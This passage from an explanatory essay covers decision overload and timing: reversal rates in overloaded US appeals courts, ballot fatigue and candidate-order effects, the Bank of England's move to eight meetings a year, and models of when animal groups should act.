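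Huang measured what happened to civil appeals on subjects such as contracts, employment and copyright, which were connected to the immigration cases only in that the same courts had to decide them. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so the surge in immigration appeals could not have changed the civil cases by overloading trial judges.

In the next table, a reversal includes any decision that overturned part of a trial court's ruling or sent the case back.

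| | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil reversal rate, 1999–2001 | about 10% | about 13% |
| Change three years into the surge | −3.8 points | −3.9 points |
| Same, only cases in which everyone had a lawyer | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| Same, also leaving out cases involving the federal government | −6.0 points | −3.6 points |

Reversal rates in the nine comparison circuits stayed about the same. In the two flooded circuits, roughly a third of the usual reversals disappeared.

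The Second Circuit had also been short of judges a few years earlier, with five of its 13 judgeships vacant by spring 1998. Its reversals had fallen sharply by then, and they recovered once the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. A change in the judges' politics probably doesn't explain this, because reversals fell after the departures and rose after the new appointments, even though both increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

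Only two circuits were flooded with cases, so the usual margins of error may be too narrow. A cruder check is to look at the other nine circuits, none of which showed the same pattern. If caseload had no effect and every pair of the 11 circuits was equally likely to stand out, the chance of it being these two would be 1 in 55. Together with the evidence from the earlier vacancy crisis, this makes a coincidence unlikely.

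The data contain little about individual cases and nothing about individual judges, so Huang could not tell how the change came about. The courts may have relied more on junior staff, for example, or postponed harder cases. One judge had warned that judges under pressure are tempted to affirm a ruling because a reversal needs a longer, researched opinion.

### Less scrutiny or more mistakes?

Huang's results are good evidence that busy courts intervened less, but they don't show that the courts made more mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trial rulings are wrong, and an appeals court reverses 130 rulings, of which 80 were wrong and 50 were right. That leaves 20 mistakes uncorrected and adds 50 new ones, for a total of 70.

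Now suppose the court becomes busier and reverses only 90 rulings. If it reverses 50 wrong rulings and 40 right ones, the total number of mistakes rises to 90. If it reverses 70 wrong rulings and 20 right ones, the total falls to 50. The reversal rate is the same in both cases.

Huang points out that deferring more to trial judges may be the best response to having less time. Suppose trial judges are right in 85% of appealed cases. If an appeals panel with enough time independently reaches the right view in 90%, it should follow its own view. If a rushed panel would be right in only 80%, it does better to affirm every ruling and be right in 85%. Forcing the rushed panel to reverse as often as it did when it had enough time would introduce errors.

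Deference limits the damage in this example, but the shortage of time still reduces accuracy from 90% to 85%. Real panels can also choose which cases to examine closely, so they may lose less accuracy. Richard Posner, one of the judges who had suspected that caseloads were increasing deference, later wrote that he had no impression that the quality of the courts' work had fallen.

The effect on fairness is clearer. Two people with identical civil cases could have had different chances on appeal because one lived in a region with more immigration cases. The Supreme Court would have trouble noticing this, since the overloaded courts could cite the same legal standards as other courts while applying them less strictly.

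### Voters at the bottom of a long ballot

Voters in many US elections make dozens of decisions at once. Augenblick and Nicholson's *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (2016) compares voters who saw the same contest at different positions on the ballot because some areas had more local contests above it. Voters who had already faced more decisions were more likely to abstain or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed.

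Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, abstentions would have been 8% lower, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the work, reports that moving a proposition down ten places raised the share of "no" votes by 1.3 percentage points and the share of blank votes by 0.7.

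If both figures are shares of all ballots, "yes" votes fell by 2.0 points. A proposition that would have won by 46,000 votes to 44,000, with 10,000 ballots left blank, would instead lose by 45,300 to 44,000.

The estimate holds only if, after the study's adjustments, areas with many local contests are otherwise similar to areas with few. However, other research on propositions in California and Texas found no sign that fatigue makes voters reject those lower on the ballot.

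As with the courts, a different result is not necessarily worse. The benchmark is how people would have voted if they were fresh, and some of the defeated propositions may have been bad ideas. Abstaining can help if the voters who skip a question know the least about it, as in the committee experiments where uninformed members should have left the decision to others. But a voter who just picks the first name on the list adds almost no information.

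Since a court ruling in 1975, California has shuffled the alphabet before each election to decide the order of candidates in local contests. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, used these lotteries to study more than 23,000 contests between 1996 and 2023. Candidates gained an average of 1.5 percentage points from being listed first. Because the order was random and the state drew it after candidates had entered, this is strong evidence that the position itself won votes.

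The advantage was close to zero in mayoral elections but reached about four points for less familiar offices, such as local finance officer and school superintendent. It was about three times as large for incumbents as for other candidates. Firoozi and Carney conclude that many voters look down the list and stop at the first candidate who seems qualified, an example of what Herbert Simon called satisficing.

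Their results suggest that voters save their attention for the offices they care about most. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it makes the outcomes of contests for minor offices depend more on chance. The study varies the order of candidates within a contest, not the number of contests before it, so it measures inattention in general rather than fatigue.

Members of online groups can face far more decisions than any of these voters. The 1,824 Polkadot referendums that Bhatt and colleagues collected amount to about two a day. If each had stayed open for the full 28 days, about 60 would have been open at once. Turnout was low, but that alone is not evidence of fatigue, because people may skip proposals that don't interest them even when there are few. A proper test would compare turnout on similar proposals in busy and quiet weeks.

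### Why the Bank of England chose eight meetings a year

Central banks can choose how often to decide. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set the UK's main interest rate, used to meet every month because the law required it. In December 2014, the Bank accepted a recommendation from Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, to hold eight regular meetings a year instead.

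In *Transparency and Accountability at the Bank of England*, the Bank of England (2014) argued that the ideal number of meetings depends on how quickly the economy changes (v in the formula) and on the resources that meetings use (k). The Bank reasoned that four weeks of new data would rarely change its view of the economy. Even before the 2008 financial crisis, the committee had changed interest rates fewer than four times a year on average. The Federal Reserve already met eight times a year, and the European Central Bank was about to do the same.

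Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said "I think we meet too often" at the press conference recorded in the Bank's *Publication of the Warsh Review and the Bank's Response* (2014). He had worked with eight meetings a year at the Bank of Canada. Eight would also fit the Bank of England's four yearly forecasts, with one meeting for each forecast and another halfway to the next, when members could check whether events had matched the forecast.

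By the formula, moving from twelve meetings a year to eight is worthwhile if a meeting costs more than 0.75v, or three quarters of the loss from leaving a typical month's drift uncorrected for a month. The Bank gave no figure for either quantity in its argument. Rates rarely changed, which suggests that the loss from waiting was small. If the need for a change arises at a random time, the average wait for the next regular meeting rises from about 15 days to 23, so each change would come about a week later.

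The Bank also kept the power to call a meeting at any time, which makes a longer gap between scheduled meetings less risky. The committee used this power in March 2020, when it cut rates at two unscheduled meetings as the pandemic spread.

The comparison with other central banks is weaker support. The Bank noted that nobody had suggested that meeting eight times a year harmed those banks' decisions, but that doesn't show it did no harm. Central banks also copy one another, so several banks with the same schedule may not have each independently judged it to be the best.

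Outside reactions were mixed. *Fewer MPC meetings?*, an opinion article published in City AM the day after the announcement, predicted that the Bank's plans would backfire. Goodhart (2015), in *The impact of changes to Bank of England meetings*, thought there might have been a case for going down to six meetings.

The Bank of England's *Confirmation of changes to the Monetary Policy Committee meeting schedule* (2016) announced the move in May 2016, after Parliament had changed the law. Britain voted to leave the European Union the following month. Simply comparing decisions before and after the move would reveal little about the schedule's effect, because the economy the committee faced also changed.

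Warsh has since become chair of the Federal Reserve and is making a similar change there. Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*, reports that the number of meetings that set interest rates will fall from eight in 2026 to seven in 2027 and six in 2028. The Fed will use the other meetings to discuss its broader strategy. Warsh also recommended the British change, so the Fed's change is not independent support for it.

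Gerlach considers the reduction from eight meetings to six minor but expects rate changes to become more likely and larger at each meeting. The random-walk model also implies larger changes. The typical change needed at a meeting grows with the square root of the interval between meetings, so it would be about 15% larger. Gerlach also expects more volatile markets and a more forward-looking policy, because each decision has to last longer. Meeting frequency varies much more than this among other central banks. Indonesia's decides every month, while those of Switzerland and Singapore decide every quarter.

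### When the question is when to act

A central bank that waits can still choose any interest rate at its next meeting. But a group deciding when to act loses options as it waits. For example, a flock of birds that spends two weeks working out the best day to migrate may find that the day has already passed.

Kao, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem for a group of animals in *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence*. At every step, each animal makes a new estimate of the best time to act and averages it with its earlier ones. After a set number of steps, the group acts at the time it has estimated, or immediately if that time has passed. With more steps, the average error first falls as the estimates improve, then rises as the best time passes.

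The pattern appears in a simplified version with one bird, whose best day to leave is equally likely to be day 5, 10 or 15. Each day the bird makes one estimate of the best day, with a standard deviation of six days, and averages its estimates. The table compares this with choosing a nesting place 5, 10 or 15 kilometres along a river. Those estimates have a standard deviation of six kilometres, and every place remains available.

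| Days spent estimating | Average error in place (km) | Average error in departure (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

More time always helps the bird choose a place, but waiting beyond about six days worsens its choice of departure day. Groups can do better because they gather estimates in parallel. A flock of 16 birds that pooled independent estimates would be off by only 1.2 days after a single day, a smaller error than the lone bird can achieve however long it waits.

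Acting too late can also be much worse than acting too early. Kao and colleagues give the example of an animal feeding in an estuary before the tide strands it. The food it gets increases steadily with the time t it stays, while the danger grows exponentially, so they set the value of leaving at time t to t − eᵗ/20. An animal with perfect timing would leave at t = 3.0.

If a lone animal's timing has a standard deviation of 2, it should aim to leave at 1.0, because staying an hour too long does more harm than leaving an hour too early. If a group of 16 averaged its members' independent timing, the standard deviation would fall to 0.5 and the group could aim for about 2.9. An animal that learned to leave at 2.9 in a large group would be in serious danger if it did the same when feeding alone.

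Kao and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether groups make more accurate timing decisions than individuals, so these predictions still need testing on real animals. The researchers suggest that the same reasoning applies to climate policy. If acting too late could cause irreversible damage while acting too early would only waste money, an uncertain government should act earlier than its best estimate suggests.
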